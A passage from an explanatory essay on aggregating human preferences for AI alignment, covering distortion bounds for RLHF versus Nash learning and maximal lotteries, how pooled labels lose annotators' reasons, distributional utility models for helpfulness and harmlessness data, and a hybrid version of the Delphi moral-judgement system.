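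*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than the standard method on artificial and real data, including data with majority cycles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) compares the problem with voting on restricted domains, where only some rankings can occur. Some restrictions, such as single-peaked ballots, make voting easier, but requiring a weighted sum can make it harder because it restricts the verdict as well as the ballots.

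### How much satisfaction a method can lose

Violating a condition may do little harm, for example when R and S are nearly the same. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the harm by its effect on average utility. Each user in their model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β represents how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

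The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility that any method could achieve, divided by the average utility that this method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

Suppose that 20 per cent of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80 per cent value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With β = 5, every response, including A, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. No method can identify A from data that look like coin tosses, even though A's average utility is 0.2 and that of the others is 0.08. People with stronger preferences choose more consistently, but not by enough to reflect how much more they care.

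A voting rule called *maximal lotteries* achieves the best possible guarantee, D. It draws the winner from a lottery that, on average, at least ties with any other option in a pairwise majority vote. On the five ballots above, it always chooses A, and for the cycle among the hospital's three patients, it gives each patient a one-third chance. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback uses the same idea. The distortion of the Borda count, and therefore of RLHF, is higher than D but at most D², which is about 6.4 when β is 5.

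These figures assume no limit on how far training can move the chatbot from its original behaviour, but developers normally set one. With such a limit, Nash learning still guarantees D, whereas the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when people seldom compare two responses with each other but often compare each of them with a third. The fitted utilities may then put the two in the wrong order, and if the limit keeps the chatbot from using the third response, it has to choose between those two. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can be so large when the compared responses are sampled from the original chatbot.

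These bounds all describe worst cases, so they don't show that existing chatbots do a poor job of satisfying people. They also assume that the aim is to satisfy users on average. That aim is reasonable for choosing between two summaries of a news article, but whether an act is wrong doesn't seem to depend on how much utility people get from the verdict.

### What the training data keep of people's reasons

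None of these methods requires people's reasons for their answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 people say it was wrong to break a promise in order to help a stranger. Thirty of them think the promise should have come first, and the other thirty object only because somebody else could have helped. If nobody else could have, the share who condemn the act should fall to 30 per cent. This drop cannot be inferred from the output of 0.6, so the classifier has to learn it from labels on other cases.

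| Method | What it keeps of people's judgements | What it keeps of their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels | The share of people on each side | Nothing directly |
| Majority labels | The larger side | Nothing directly |
| One output for each annotator | Who disagrees with whom | Patterns that may reflect a person's values |
| Pooled comparisons, one utility for each option | A single ranking | Nothing directly |
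| Pooled comparisons, weighted features | A single ranking | One set of weights, which may be nobody's |

Delphi's short phrases preserve a little more, since calling it "dangerous" to throw a metal ball and "rude" to throw a meatball at least indicates the kind of objection. But Jiang and colleagues took some of the phrases in the training data from a list they had written themselves, choosing them based only on whether people had approved of the action. Those phrases don't show what an annotator objected to.

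Combining judgements can also obscure the reasons behind them when those reasons come from the instructions rather than from the annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which people had compared chatbot responses for either helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained one utility model on each half of the data and another on both halves, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response 52 per cent of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4 per cent, and the combined one 25 per cent. The combined model represented both reasons with a single utility, so a very helpful response could score well despite being harmful.

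The researchers then fitted a range of possible utilities to each response instead of a single number. A response that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, because it does well in one half of the data and badly in the other. When they judged each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, one version of the model rated the harmful response higher only 13 per cent of the time. It was still 66 per cent accurate at predicting which harmless response people found more helpful, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary combined model. The method can detect that people's reasons conflict even if nobody recorded those reasons, but it can't identify what they are.

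Jiang and colleagues tried to make the reasons explicit in a hybrid version of Delphi. For an action such as "mass genocide for the greater good", the program collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole action, on paraphrases of it and on its parts. It adds verdicts from rules based on ten moral principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then checks the verdicts for contradictions, discards some verdicts, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

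To decide which verdicts to discard, the program gives a weight of 3 to verdicts on the whole action or a paraphrase of it, and a weight of 1 to all others. The score is the total weight of the verdicts it keeps, minus 1 point for each contradiction between two of them. Discarding a verdict therefore raises the score if the number of remaining verdicts that contradict it is greater than its weight. In the genocide example, the program discards the favourable verdict on "achieve a greater good" and condemns the action.

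The hybrid did 3.7 percentage points better than Delphi on difficult questions from the website and 2.0 points worse on the Norm Bank. Users can see which verdicts it kept, so it comes closer to a reason-based model than Delphi does. But the reasons come from Gert's principles and Delphi's predictions, not from the people who supplied the labels. The program can also apply the same principle to the whole action and to its parts, and give each result its own vote. "Do not kill" may therefore count more than once simply because of how the researchers wrote the rules.
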